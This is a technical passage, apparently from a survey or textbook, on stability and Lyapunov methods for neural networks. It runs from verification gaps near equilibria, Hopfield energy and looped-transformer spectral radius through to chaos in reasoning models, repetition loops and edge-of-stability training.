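V can't decrease at the equilibrium, and near it, the decrease is smaller than the verifier's tolerance or rounding error. In the two-ReLU example, D(x) = −0.5x near zero, so with δ = 0.001, dReal could report a violation at any positive state below 0.002. Verifiers therefore leave out a small zone around the equilibrium. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about 0.1 (after rescaling) for the two-stage method, 0.01 for LyZNet, 0.0001 for Fossil and 0.000001 for Hyperlyve.

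Part of Hyperlyve's advantage comes from using a piecewise-affine V. Near the equilibrium, such a V typically decreases at a rate proportional to |x|, while a smooth V decreases at a rate proportional to |x|². A numerical error of 10⁻⁸ therefore hides the decrease of a smooth V within about 10⁻⁴ of the equilibrium, but hides that of a piecewise-affine V only within about 10⁻⁸.

Some checks add a tolerance to the condition instead of leaving out a zone. An example program in the tutorial by Li and colleagues proves that

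V(f(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶

V may rise slightly near the equilibrium. It is certain to fall only where it is at least 10⁻⁵, so trajectories that stay in the region approach the set where V is at most 10⁻⁵.

In both cases, the proof shows that the state gets close to the equilibrium, not that it converges to it. The zone could contain a second equilibrium or a small cycle. The final neighbourhood can also be larger than the zone. In continuous time, trajectories end up in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the zone. If V lies between a|x| and b|x|, this set can reach b/a times as far from the equilibrium as the zone does.

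For many engineering purposes, it is enough to prove convergence to within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium. Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself requires a separate argument for the states near it, and a quadratic function usually provides one. For f(x) = 0.5x + x³, for example, we already know that V(x) = x² decreases at every nonzero state with |x| < 0.707. The verifier then only has to check the states further out.

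Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, build this argument into the candidate. They work in continuous time and use

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx

where φ is a neural network. Near zero, the first term is almost quadratic as well. They choose P so that the two quadratic parts add up to αP₁, where P₁ solves the continuous-time Lyapunov equation AᵀP₁ + P₁A = −I for the Jacobian A. V then changes at the rate −α|x|² plus a remainder of at most K|x|³, so it falls wherever |x| is below α/K (and not zero). They calculate K from the norms of the network's weights and bounds on the derivatives of f.

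dReal then checks the states outside this radius, in small squares around the points of a grid. If it reports a violation in a square, they drop that grid point and all points with a higher V. On two systems with two variables, the learned V gave a larger region than quadratic functions did. In these tests they set the radius to 10⁻⁴ and don't report what their formula gives. The proof has no gap only if the formula's radius is at least that large.

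The quadratic function can also be separate from V. If it proves convergence from every state in the final neighbourhood, V only has to show that trajectories reach that neighbourhood. Hyperlyve could use this to cover its zone, since for most systems a quadratic function works much further out than 10⁻⁶.

### Statistical certificates

None of these proofs is practical for a general system with hundreds of variables. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) replace the proof with a statistical estimate of the highest rate at which V changes in the region. They exclude a small sublevel set around the equilibrium, assuming that a local argument has already certified it.

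1. Start many searches at random states, and let each climb towards higher rates of change, with random noise added to every step.
2. Divide the results into blocks and keep the highest value from each block.
3. Fit a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, to these values. The distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
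4. Resample the block maxima many times to get an upper confidence limit for this end.
5. Accept the region if the limit is negative and the distribution fits the data.

On a two-variable oscillator, SCORE certified nearly the same region as sum-of-squares programming, an exact method for polynomial systems. SCORE also accepted a region for a 500-variable system, at a stated confidence of 99.99%.

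That figure depends on assumptions the method can't check. The searches must have run long enough to represent the distribution in the theory, and the rate of change must have a single highest peak (or a few equally high ones), not a plateau. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a conditional certificate. If every search misses a narrow peak, the fit may look excellent and the region may still contain a violation.

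The estimate also becomes more sensitive to small fitting errors as the number of variables N grows. For an ordinary rounded peak, the theory gives the distribution a shape parameter of −2/N, which puts its upper end N/2 scale units above its location parameter. That distance is one unit for two variables but 250 units for 500, so with many variables the certificate depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. With 500 variables, fitting a shape parameter of −0.005 instead of −0.004 moves the upper end by 50 units.

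A probabilistic region of attraction is a set in which all but a small share of starting states converge, at a stated level of confidence. This is a weaker guarantee, but it requires fewer assumptions and no Lyapunov function for the larger region. To test such a set, we draw starting states from it at random and simulate each until it enters a small set that a local proof already covers. If a million in a row succeed, we have 95% confidence that at most about three in a million starting states fail. As with random checks of the decrease condition, this bound doesn't depend on the number of variables.

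But the guarantee applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution, and a disturbance or an attacker may push the system into the rare states that fail.

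## Networks that feed their output back: recurrent networks, looped transformers and language models

The methods described so far search for a Lyapunov function and then check it. For one classic recurrent network, the Lyapunov function follows directly from the update rule and holds for every state.

### The energy of a Hopfield network

John Hopfield described this network in 1982 as a model of memory. It has N neurons, and each neuron i has a value sᵢ of 1 or −1. A weight wᵢⱼ connects neurons i and j. The weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), and no neuron connects to itself. To update neuron i, we compute

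hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·sⱼ

and set sᵢ to the sign of hᵢ, or leave it alone if hᵢ is zero. The energy of a state is

E = −½·Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ

Suppose an update flips neuron i. Each product sᵢ·sⱼ occurs twice in the double sum, once with wᵢⱼ and once with wⱼᵢ. Because these weights are equal, the factor ½ cancels the doubling, and the terms that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢ·hᵢ. The flip doesn't change hᵢ, which depends only on the other neurons. Before the flip, sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so these terms add up to |hᵢ|, and after it they add up to −|hᵢ|. Each flip therefore lowers E by 2|hᵢ|, and an update without a flip leaves E unchanged.

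So every flip lowers the energy E, and the network can't return to an earlier state. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the flips must stop. If every neuron continues to be updated, the final state is an equilibrium.

The proof requires updating one neuron at a time. For example, two neurons joined by a weight of 1 have energy E = −s₁·s₂. From (1, −1), updating either neuron alone gives (−1, −1) or (1, 1), which lowers E from 1 to −1, and the network stays there. If both neurons update together, each takes the other's old value, so the network alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever and E stays at 1. Euler steps that are too long fail in a similar way.

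Simultaneous updates have a Lyapunov function of their own, which depends on two consecutive states:

L(t) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·sᵢ(t)·sⱼ(t−1)

By symmetry, one step changes L by −Σᵢ (sᵢ(t+1) − sᵢ(t−1))·hᵢ(t). No term of this change is positive, because sᵢ(t+1) has the sign of hᵢ(t). The network therefore ends either in an equilibrium or in a two-state cycle, as in the example.

The energy proves that the network settles, but not that it settles on the right memory. To store a pattern p, one sets wᵢⱼ = pᵢ·pⱼ. With five neurons and the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), every weight is 1. Suppose we start with three neurons at −1 and two at 1. For each of the two, h is −2, so both flip, and the network ends with all five at −1. The energy has fallen from 2 to −10, exactly the energy of the stored pattern, but every neuron is wrong. Storing several patterns can also create equilibria that mix them. (Autoencoders,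 networks that learn to reproduce their input, can store training examples as equilibria too.)

### What contraction costs a recurrent network

Ordinary training doesn't keep the weights symmetric, so a trained recurrent network usually has no such energy. A basic one computes

x(t+1) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·u(t))

where x is the memory, u(t) is the input at step t, and W and U are weight matrices. Tanh never moves two numbers further apart. If the operator norm of W is some q below 1, each step therefore brings any two memories closer by at least the factor q, provided both receive the same input. This condition makes sense even when changing inputs rule out a fixed equilibrium.

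The same inequality limits memory. If two copies of the network receive inputs that differ at only one step, at most a fraction qᵏ of the resulting difference between their states remains after k further steps. For q = 0.9, less than 1% remains after 44 steps, and for q = 0.99, after 459 steps. A contraction can't store even one bit indefinitely, because that requires two states that stay apart. The single neuron x(t+1) = tanh(2·x(t)) can store one because it has asymptotically stable equilibria near 0.96 and −0.96 and its state never changes sign, but its weight of 2 exceeds the norm limit.

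In *Stable Recurrent Models* (2019), Miller and Hardt tested how much this matters. They proved that feed-forward networks, which have no memory, can approximate stable recurrent ones. If we replace the memory from k steps ago with zero, the current memory changes by at most qᵏ times the size of that earlier memory. A feed-forward network with k layers can then carry out the remaining k steps from the last k inputs alone. In their experiments, recurrent networks with a hard stability limit often did as well as unconstrained ones on standard sequence tasks. One reading is that those tasks needed little long-term memory, in which case the limit could still hurt performance on tasks that need more.

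A Lyapunov exponent measures stability along a trajectory instead of imposing it. For a very small difference d between two trajectories, it is the limit of

(1/t)·ln(|d(t)|/|d(0)|)

as t grows. The neuron with weight 2 has a slope of 0.17 at its stable equilibria, so its exponent there is ln 0.17, or about −1.8. A negative exponent is therefore compatible with permanent memory. It describes only trajectories that are already close, while contraction applies to every pair of states.

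Exponents also matter for training, because gradients travel backwards through the same Jacobians. With an exponent of −0.1, a gradient shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 steps, and with +0.1 it grows by the same factor. Values near zero avoid both problems. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) traces this idea back to a 1988 study by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, which found that random recurrent networks can become chaotic. A 2004 study found that recurrent networks compute best near the boundary between order and chaos. Tomihari and Karakida (2025) found that normalisation brings the largest exponent of transformers close to zero.

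### Looped transformers: three cases by spectral radius

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or the cells of a puzzle, with one vector per token. Its attention layers update each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run more iterations on harder problems without more weights.

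In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) asks when a looped transformer can run for any number of iterations and still give a useful answer. If the input enters only as the starting state, the loop's behaviour near an equilibrium depends on the spectral radius ρ of the Jacobian at that equilibrium.

**When ρ is below 1**, the loop converges from nearby states, but the effect of the starting state fades. By the chain rule, this effect is the product of the Jacobians of all iterations, and near the equilibrium each iteration multiplies it by roughly ρ. For ρ = 0.9, about 4% remains after 30 iterations and about 10⁻²³ after 500. Since the question appears only in the starting state, a small change to it no longer changes the result.

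When ρ is above 1, the equilibrium is unstable. Rounding errors alone are enough to push the state away, so in practice the loop never settles there.

When ρ equals 1, the loop converges more slowly than any geometric sequence, if it converges at all. Training also becomes unstable as an eigenvalue of the Jacobian J approaches 1 from below, because the sensitivity of the equilibrium to the weights contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹. An eigenvalue of 0.99 makes this factor 100 in the corresponding direction.

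A loop with ρ below 1 may still have several equilibria. Labovich proves, under a mild assumption, that for almost all weights these equilibria are isolated points. They are also fixed before the input arrives, so the input can only determine which one the loop reaches. This limitation is weaker than it may seem, because isolated equilibria can be very numerous and the answers to a puzzle are discrete anyway. Hopfield networks work the same way. The more practical obstacle is that training gets almost no gradient from the input once the loop has nearly settled.

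Feeding the question in again at every iteration, as NAIS-Net does with its input, removes the conflict. Labovich calls this recall. The loop x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + u settles at 2u from any starting state, so its final state depends only on the input u. In general, a small change in the input moves the equilibrium by (I − J)⁻¹·B times that change, where J and B are the derivatives of one iteration with respect to the state and the input. This shift is usually nonzero, even when the loop is strongly stable.

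### Sudoku, chess and long sums

Labovich trained small looped transformers, with about a million weights, on up to 30 iterations of the loop and tested them with 500 iterations on harder problems. In one task, the network had to tell whether the running sum of a string of bits was odd or even. It was trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Without recall, every configuration scored 0% on the long strings, while the best networks with recall solved essentially all of them.

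The loops without recall did better than that on puzzles of the same difficulty as in training. With one common type of normalisation, they solved at best 28% of Sudokus, compared with 52% for loops with recall. An ordinary 15-layer transformer with about twelve times as many weights solved 3%. For chess puzzles, the corresponding figures were 29% without recall, 73% with recall and 77% for the ordinary transformer, so looping gave no advantage there.

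Labovich also checked whether looped networks trained on Sudoku settled, using five puzzles for each network. "External" recall mixes the puzzle into the running state, and "internal" recall adds it only to the update. These are the results for networks with one block.

| Normalisation | Recall | Learning rate | Loops that settled | Average ρ | Hard Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each layer | Internal | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | 0.89 | 37.1% |
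| After each layer | External | 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 | 16.2% |
| Before each layer | External | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 | 21.0% |
| Before each layer | External | 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Before each layer | Internal | 0.001 | 0 of 5 | – | 1.6% |

The network that solved the most hard puzzles settled on only two of the five test inputs, while another that settled on four solved none. Five inputs are too few to estimate a rate, but the table shows that settling doesn't make an answer correct. Labovich likewise treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for reliable looping.

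ρ was below 1 wherever a loop settled, which is expected because loops rarely reach an equilibrium with a larger ρ. The more informative test removed the normalisation from the Jacobian at the same states, which raised ρ from 0.89 to 3.96 in the first network and from 0.96 to 5.59 in the second. Normalising after each layer therefore holds back growth. The best loop with this kind of normalisation also beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on hard Sudokus and 4.5 on hard chess puzzles.

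These are all local results. To prove that a loop converges from every state, one could try to make it a contraction, as Lam (2026) does in *Energy-Entropy Regularization* for a transformer with a single attention head. In one version of Lam's condition, an iteration stretches differences by at most

(2‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖ + ‖S‖)·‖W_V‖

Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are the weights of the attention layer, and S is the table of attention weights, whose rows each sum to 1. The norms of S and W_V are the square roots of the sums of their squared entries. For 1,000 tokens, ‖S‖ is 1 if every token attends equally to all the others, but about 32 if each attends to a single token. Lam's test task is to find an earlier copy of the current token and return the token after it, which calls for attention concentrated on a single token. With ‖S‖ near 32, ‖W_V‖ would have to be below about 0.03.

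The theorem also covers a different loop from the one Lam trained. It concerns Z(t+1) = F(X + Z(t)), while the trained network computes Z(t+1) = Z(t) + F(X + Z(t)). If F halves its argument and X is zero, the first loop converges to zero and the second grows by half at every iteration. Lam's network, with only eight numbers per token, did learn the task on sequences of 1,000 tokens. This is evidence that the added penalties help training, but it doesn't prove that the loop converges.

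### Parcae's limit on the carried state

Parcae, a looped language model that Prairie, Novack and colleagues introduced in 2026, limits only part of the loop. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studies a small version of it, with the update

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + f(h(t), e)

The block f receives the encoded question e at every iteration. The carry a is the fraction of the old state that the loop keeps, with a separate value for each channel (each coordinate of a token's vector). Parcae computes this value as exp(−Δ·exp(λ)) with a positive Δ, so it always lies between 0 and 1 for any λ, and training needs no penalty to enforce this limit.

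Buehlmaier proves that, with layer normalisation inside the block, the size of f can't exceed some number B. If the largest carry is r, then

|h(t)| ≤ rᵗ·|h(0)| + B/(1 − r)

The state therefore stays bounded and an equilibrium exists, but the loop may not converge to it. For example, h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) − 2·tanh(h(t)) has a carry of 0.5 and a bounded second term, yet from almost any starting value it ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03.

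Some of Buehlmaier's loops behaved like this too. Of ten loops with random weights, one was still moving after 20,000 iterations at a carry of 0.3, and two at 0.95. In a larger test with a carry of 0.9, the share that didn't settle reached 29% for the widest networks. When loops settled, ρ was always below 1, averaging 0.84 at a carry of 0.3 and 0.99 at 0.95.

When every channel had the same carry, the operator norm at these equilibria was above 1, so a disturbance can grow before dying out, as in the linear example at the start.

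A large carry keeps information for longer but makes the loop settle more slowly. Layer normalisation subtracts each token's mean, so adding the same number to all of a token's channels doesn't change f, and only the carry acts on that shift. If all channels share one carry, that carry is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian, so ρ is at least that large. One channel with a large carry can slow the whole loop. A loop settled in 168 iterations with all 32 carries at 0.5, but took 1,535 with one of them at 0.99.

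### A correct answer that disappears as the loop settles

In July 2026 Buehlmaier reported a trained loop that answers correctly without reaching an equilibrium. The task was to copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to a position seven places later. Each token could attend only to itself and its predecessor, so the symbol moved one place per iteration and needed seven iterations to arrive. Training always used eight iterations.

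| Iterations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | chance (about 7%) |
| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more | chance |

The loop settled after about 60 further iterations, and by then the network's output layer could no longer recover the symbol. Training had made the equilibrium more stable, lowering ρ from 0.84 to about 0.72 on the two inputs tested. But at the eighth iteration, when the loop produced its answer, the spectral radius of the Jacobian was still above 1 (1.24 and 1.66), so small differences could still grow. Making the equilibrium more stable therefore did not improve the answer.

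This happened even though the loop had recall, meaning that it received the question at every iteration. A more important factor is that training rewarded the correct answer only at iteration eight. When Buehlmaier instead drew the number of iterations at random between 7 and 16, the loop answered well across that range, but accuracy still dropped outside the range. Accuracy at eight iterations was 94% in one run and 66% in another.

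Networks didn't need the carry when the number of iterations was fixed. Those trained with the carry frozen at 0.5, 0.02 or 0 all learned the task, so the block can pass the symbol on by itself. But setting the carry to zero after training with a learned carry reduced accuracy from 100% to 14%. When the number of iterations was random, networks with a carry of 0 or 0.02 never learned the task, while those with a carry of 0.5 did.

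These networks had at most 32 channels, far fewer than a practical language model. In Parcae itself, the loss approaches a limit exponentially as iterations are added. Buehlmaier hypothesizes that the loop produces this pattern by converging at a geometric rate.

### Growth across the layers of a language model

In an ordinary language model, each token passes through a fixed stack of different layers, each of which adds its output to a running state. The practical concern is that the numbers in this state grow too large. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two placements of the normalisation: Pre-LN, which normalises only the input to each layer, and Peri-LN, which also normalises the output.

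With Peri-LN, each layer can add only a limited amount. After D blocks of two layers each, the average absolute value in the state is at most

(its initial size) + 2D·(γ + β)

where γ and β are the largest scale and shift in the output normalisation. The bound grows linearly with depth. For Pre-LN with weight decay, which keeps weights small, Kan and colleagues derive a bound proportional to (1 + C)ᴰ, which grows exponentially.

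This exponential bound is loose, and as an upper bound it doesn't show that the state grows exponentially. Pre-LN normalises each layer's input, so for given weights each layer's output has a maximum size. Buehlmaier's bound B follows from the same reasoning. If K is the largest of these maximum sizes, the state can grow by at most 2D·K, which is again linear in depth. Pre-LN can still produce much larger states, because K depends on weights that training can make large. In a trained GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, growth stayed below the exponential bound.

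Kan and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights, five times in each setting.

| Normalisation | Failed runs, with weight decay | Failed runs, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Peri-LN | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| None | 5 of 5 | not reported |

Across both columns, Pre-LN failed in four of ten runs and Peri-LN failed in none of ten. If both were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

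Multiplying each layer's output by 0.1, which amounts to taking a shorter Euler step, also helped. The smallest Pre-LN model had a loss of 5.43 after an unstable run without this scaling, and 3.13 with it. With Peri-LN, the loss fell only from 3.12 to 3.10.

### When two chains of reasoning separate

A language model writes one token at a time and adds each to its own input, so the generated text forms a second process. Jaca and colleagues tested how sensitive this process is in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the numbers that encode the prompt. The model always chose its most probable token, so any difference between two texts came from the perturbation or from rounding.

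In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the distance between the hidden states sometimes even shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one of the texts. From that token on, it was continuing two different texts, and the two quickly separated.

To find out how the perturbation persisted, the team limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the texts never diverged, and with very small windows they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows they stayed identical, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it could change a token. With large windows they diverged, but later than with very small windows. These results are good evidence that attention carries the perturbation forward.

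Jaca and colleagues describe the behaviour as a signature of chaos, but they could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. The exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference grows over a long time, whereas here the separation comes in jumps and soon reaches its maximum. A jump can also occur without exponential growth. For example, if the two best tokens have scores of 2.000 and 1.999, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order, while a change of 0.0001 has no effect on the choice.

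The team also measured the layers directly and found that the attention and feed-forward parts had Jacobians with norms above 1 in every layer. A second model with 3.8 billion weights gave similar results. But norms above 1 don't imply a positive exponent. In the layer measurements, perturbations stopped shrinking at about 0.0005, which the team attributes to the use of 16-bit numbers. The perturbations in the text experiment were about as small, so rounding may have caused some of the divergence. The experiments show that tiny changes can lead to a different text. The team measured distances between texts and between hidden states, but didn't measure how often the final answer changed.

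### Repetition loops and repeated rewriting

Language models can also get stuck and repeat the same phrase. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats such a loop as a well from which random sampling lets the model escape. Suppose the score of the repeated token exceeds that of its best competitor by Δ. At sampling temperature T, which sets how random the choice is, the chance of leaving at a given step is roughly

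e^(−Δ/T)

For Δ = 5, this is about 1 in 150 at T = 1 and 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.5. Leaving within about N steps requires a temperature of around Δ/ln N, which is 1.09 for 100 steps and 0.72 for 1,000.

Farid checked the formula on twelve repetition loops of GPT-2, computing the escape probabilities exactly from the model's scores. The value of Δ that fitted these probabilities was 5% to 12% higher than the measured score gap. The gap widened as a loop continued and then levelled off. Farid also tried three ways of adjusting the sampling to break loops. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

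If the gap stays bounded and the temperature is above zero, the model eventually leaves the loop with probability 1. Such a loop traps the text for a long time but isn't an attractor in the strict sense. The full state of the process is also the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so can never return to an earlier value. Statements about loops therefore describe only the most recent tokens, as Farid points out.

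Repeated rewriting avoids this second problem, because each new text replaces the old one. In a 2025 study, Z. Wang, Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output. The texts settled into short cycles, typically alternating between two versions. Farid's survey classes this result as measured, not proved.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared repeated paraphrasing with repeated negation. A separate model turned each text into a vector, and two texts counted as highly similar if their calibrated similarity score was above about 0.65. A run of texts counted as a cluster if each was similar enough to the one before and all stayed close to their common centre, apart from brief exceptions. Tacheny calls the centre of such a cluster an attractor. With the same language model, paraphrasing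 produced lasting clusters and negation produced none. Neither produced sustained alternation between clusters. This doesn't contradict the two-text cycles, because two similar paraphrases count as one cluster.

Tacheny calls the paraphrasing loop "contractive", meaning only that one sequence of texts stayed within one cluster for as long as the experiment ran. The loop can't be a contraction in the sense used here, because a contraction would bring every starting text to the same final text, and paraphrases of a recipe and a legal contract should not end up identical.

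### Is there a theorem behind the word "attractor"?

Tacheny justifies such working definitions by pointing out that classical stability theorems often assume a derivative or a Lipschitz bound, and nobody can verify either for a prompt that turns one text into another. The derivative doesn't exist in the usual sense, because no other text is arbitrarily close to a given one. Measuring distances between embedding vectors doesn't solve this, since two different texts can have nearly the same vector and still lead to different continuations.

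The objection rules out proofs about text that rely on Jacobians or Lyapunov exponents, but other proofs are still possible. If the length of the text is limited, there are only finitely many possible texts, and if the model always picks its most probable token, it always rewrites a given text the same way. Repeated rewriting must therefore eventually return to an earlier text and repeat exactly from there, either staying at one fixed text or cycling through several.

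We can conclude almost nothing about practice from this theorem, because the first repetition could come far too late for anyone to see it. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The theorem doesn't imply that the cycles in paraphrasing are short and appear quickly, which was measured for particular models and prompts. That measurement doesn't show that nearby texts lead to the same cycle, which asymptotic stability would require.

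The direct method doesn't need a derivative either. A Hopfield network has only discrete states, and its energy can still be used to prove that it settles. A language model lacks a quantity that falls with every rewrite, whatever the text. The program that runs the loop can supply one by accepting a rewrite only if it has fewer tokens than the previous text and stopping otherwise. Each accepted rewrite then shortens the text by at least one token, so a text of 500 tokens allows at most 500 accepted rewrites. The proof holds for any model and any prompt because it relies only on the acceptance rule, but it doesn't show whether the final text is good.

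## Training itself as a dynamical system

Training also applies a map over and over, with the list w of all the network's weights as its state. Gradient descent, the simplest update rule, moves the weights a short way downhill on the loss L:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·∇L(w(t))

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Unlike repeated rewriting, training comes with an obvious candidate for a quantity that falls at every step, because the whole purpose of an update is to lower the loss.

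### The limit on the step size

The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so every minimum is an equilibrium. The Jacobian of the update there is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. An eigenvalue λ of H gives the Jacobian an eigenvalue 1 − ηλ, so, as in the Euler example, ηλ must lie between 0 and 2. The largest eigenvalue of H, the sharpness S, sets the tightest limit. If all eigenvalues are positive, the minimum is asymptotically stable when

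η·S < 2

The loss L(w) = 25w² has sharpness 50, so the step size must stay below 0.04. With a step of 0.03, each update multiplies w by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. From w = 1, the weight moves to −0.5 and then 0.25, and the loss falls from 25 to 6.25 and then 1.56. With a step of 0.05, the factor is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the loss climbs from 25 to 56 and then 127.

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous update to the new one, which changes the largest sharpness at which gradient descent is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives this limit as (2 + 2β)/η for the standard form (Polyak's) and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)·η) for Nesterov's. With β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η for Polyak's form, nearly twice the 2/η of plain gradient descent, and about 1.36/η for Nesterov's, which is lower than plain gradient descent's.

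In a real network, many different sets of weights compute the same function, so minima usually form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points. None of these minima is asymptotically stable, as with the equilibria of the ReLU version of NAIS-Net. A minimum is still unstable if ηS is above 2, and gradient descent almost never converges to it.

### When the loss is a Lyapunov function

Suppose the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere. A step along −∇L gains η|∇L|² to first order, and the curvature takes back at most ½ℓη²|∇L|². Together these give the descent inequality:

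L(w(t+1)) ≤ L(w(t)) − η·(1 − ηℓ/2)·|∇L(w(t))|²

For η below 2/ℓ, the loss falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. If the loss has bounded sublevel sets and its minimum is the only point with zero gradient, then the loss minus its minimum value is a Lyapunov function and training converges to the minimum. Network losses rarely meet these conditions. When they don't, the inequality shows only that the gradient tends to zero, so training may still approach a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

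The bound ℓ has to hold along the whole path, not just at the minimum. For example, the loss L(w) = w²/2 + w⁴/4 has sharpness 1 + 3w², which is 1 at the minimum, w = 0. A step size of η = 0.5 easily satisfies the local stability condition there. But each update multiplies w by 0.5 − 0.5w², so training converges from w = 1.7 and diverges from w = 1.8, where the first two updates give −2.02 and 3.09.

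### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from all the training data. One network had two hidden layers and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which sets the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of H, more widely at each step, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

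The sharpness then stopped rising and stayed at or just above 200. On a quadratic loss, training would have diverged from there, but here the loss kept falling over long stretches, if not at every step. The team named this regime the edge of stability and found it in many architectures, including a transformer trained on text. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

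A small enough step avoids the edge of stability, but it can make training much slower. In one experiment, the sharpness of a standard image network (a VGG) rose from 6.3 to 2,228 when it was trained with practically infinitesimal steps. A stable step would therefore have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 updates. With a step of 0.16, it took 329. For this network, the descent inequality applies only to runs that take at least 50 times as many updates as necessary.

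The rule has exceptions. Very wide networks sharpen less, and with the usual classification loss the sharpness tends to drop at the end of training. When each update uses a small random batch of data, as in most practical training, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, and smaller batches keep it lower.

### Why training doesn't diverge

An example with two weights shows how training can withstand instability. Let L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)². Every point on the curve xy = 1 is a minimum, with sharpness x² + y². With η = 0.1, the sharpness limit for stability is 2/η = 20. Training starts right next to the minimum at (5, 0.2), which is unstable because its sharpness is 25.04.

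| Step | x | y | x² + y² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 25.0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 25.1 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 4.98 | 0.46 | 25.0 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 4.49 | 1.13 | 21.5 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 3.58 | 0.35 | 12.9 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 3.57 | 0.28 | 12.8 | 0.00002 |

The loss rises more than 6,000-fold and then falls almost to zero, because the oscillation carries the weights to a flatter minimum that is stable at this step size. The local condition correctly rules out the minimum at (5, 0.2), but it doesn't determine where the weights go next, so training can succeed even when a minimum fails the condition.

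Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the general mechanism with the cubic term of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Let a be the displacement along the top eigenvector and s the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately,

a(t+1) = −(1 + η·s(t))·a(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + η·(p − q·a(t)²/2)

Here p is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and q is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient. The process goes through a cycle:

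1. While a is small, the sharpness rises by about ηp per step.
2. Once s is positive, a changes sign at every step and grows. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 205, it grows by 5% per step, or tenfold in 48 steps.
3. When |a| exceeds √(2p/q), the cubic term outweighs p and the sharpness falls.
4. Below the limit the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

In continuous time, these equations for |a| and s have a conserved quantity,

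V = z − ln z − 1 + s²/p, with z = q·a²/(2p)

V is zero at the balance point, where |a| = √(2p/q) and s = 0, and positive everywhere else. V stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless oscillator, which proves that the oscillation remains bounded but not that it dies out. The bound doesn't carry over exactly to the discrete equations above, because V slowly grows near the balance point, just as Euler steps add energy to a frictionless oscillator. Damian and colleagues account for the terms left out here in their full theorem. They assume that descent keeps pushing the sharpness up and that only one direction is unstable, and show that training then approximately minimises the loss subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η.

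In the two-weight example, sharpness ends well below its limit because nothing pushes it back up. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) construct a simple function for which sharpness ends just below 2/η, as it does in networks, and prove why.

### A loss that falls on average

The loss can still serve as a Lyapunov function if we evaluate it along the smooth path around which the weights zigzag. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) derives a differential equation for this path, called the central flow. The loss falls steadily along the path, and the oscillation around it adds to the observed loss. In a direction with sharpness 2/η, an oscillation of size σ adds ½·(2/η)·σ² = σ²/η, so with η = 0.01 an oscillation of 0.05 adds 0.25. The derivation is informal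 and covers only full-batch training, but the equation closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) starts instead from a function of two consecutive weight vectors, the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

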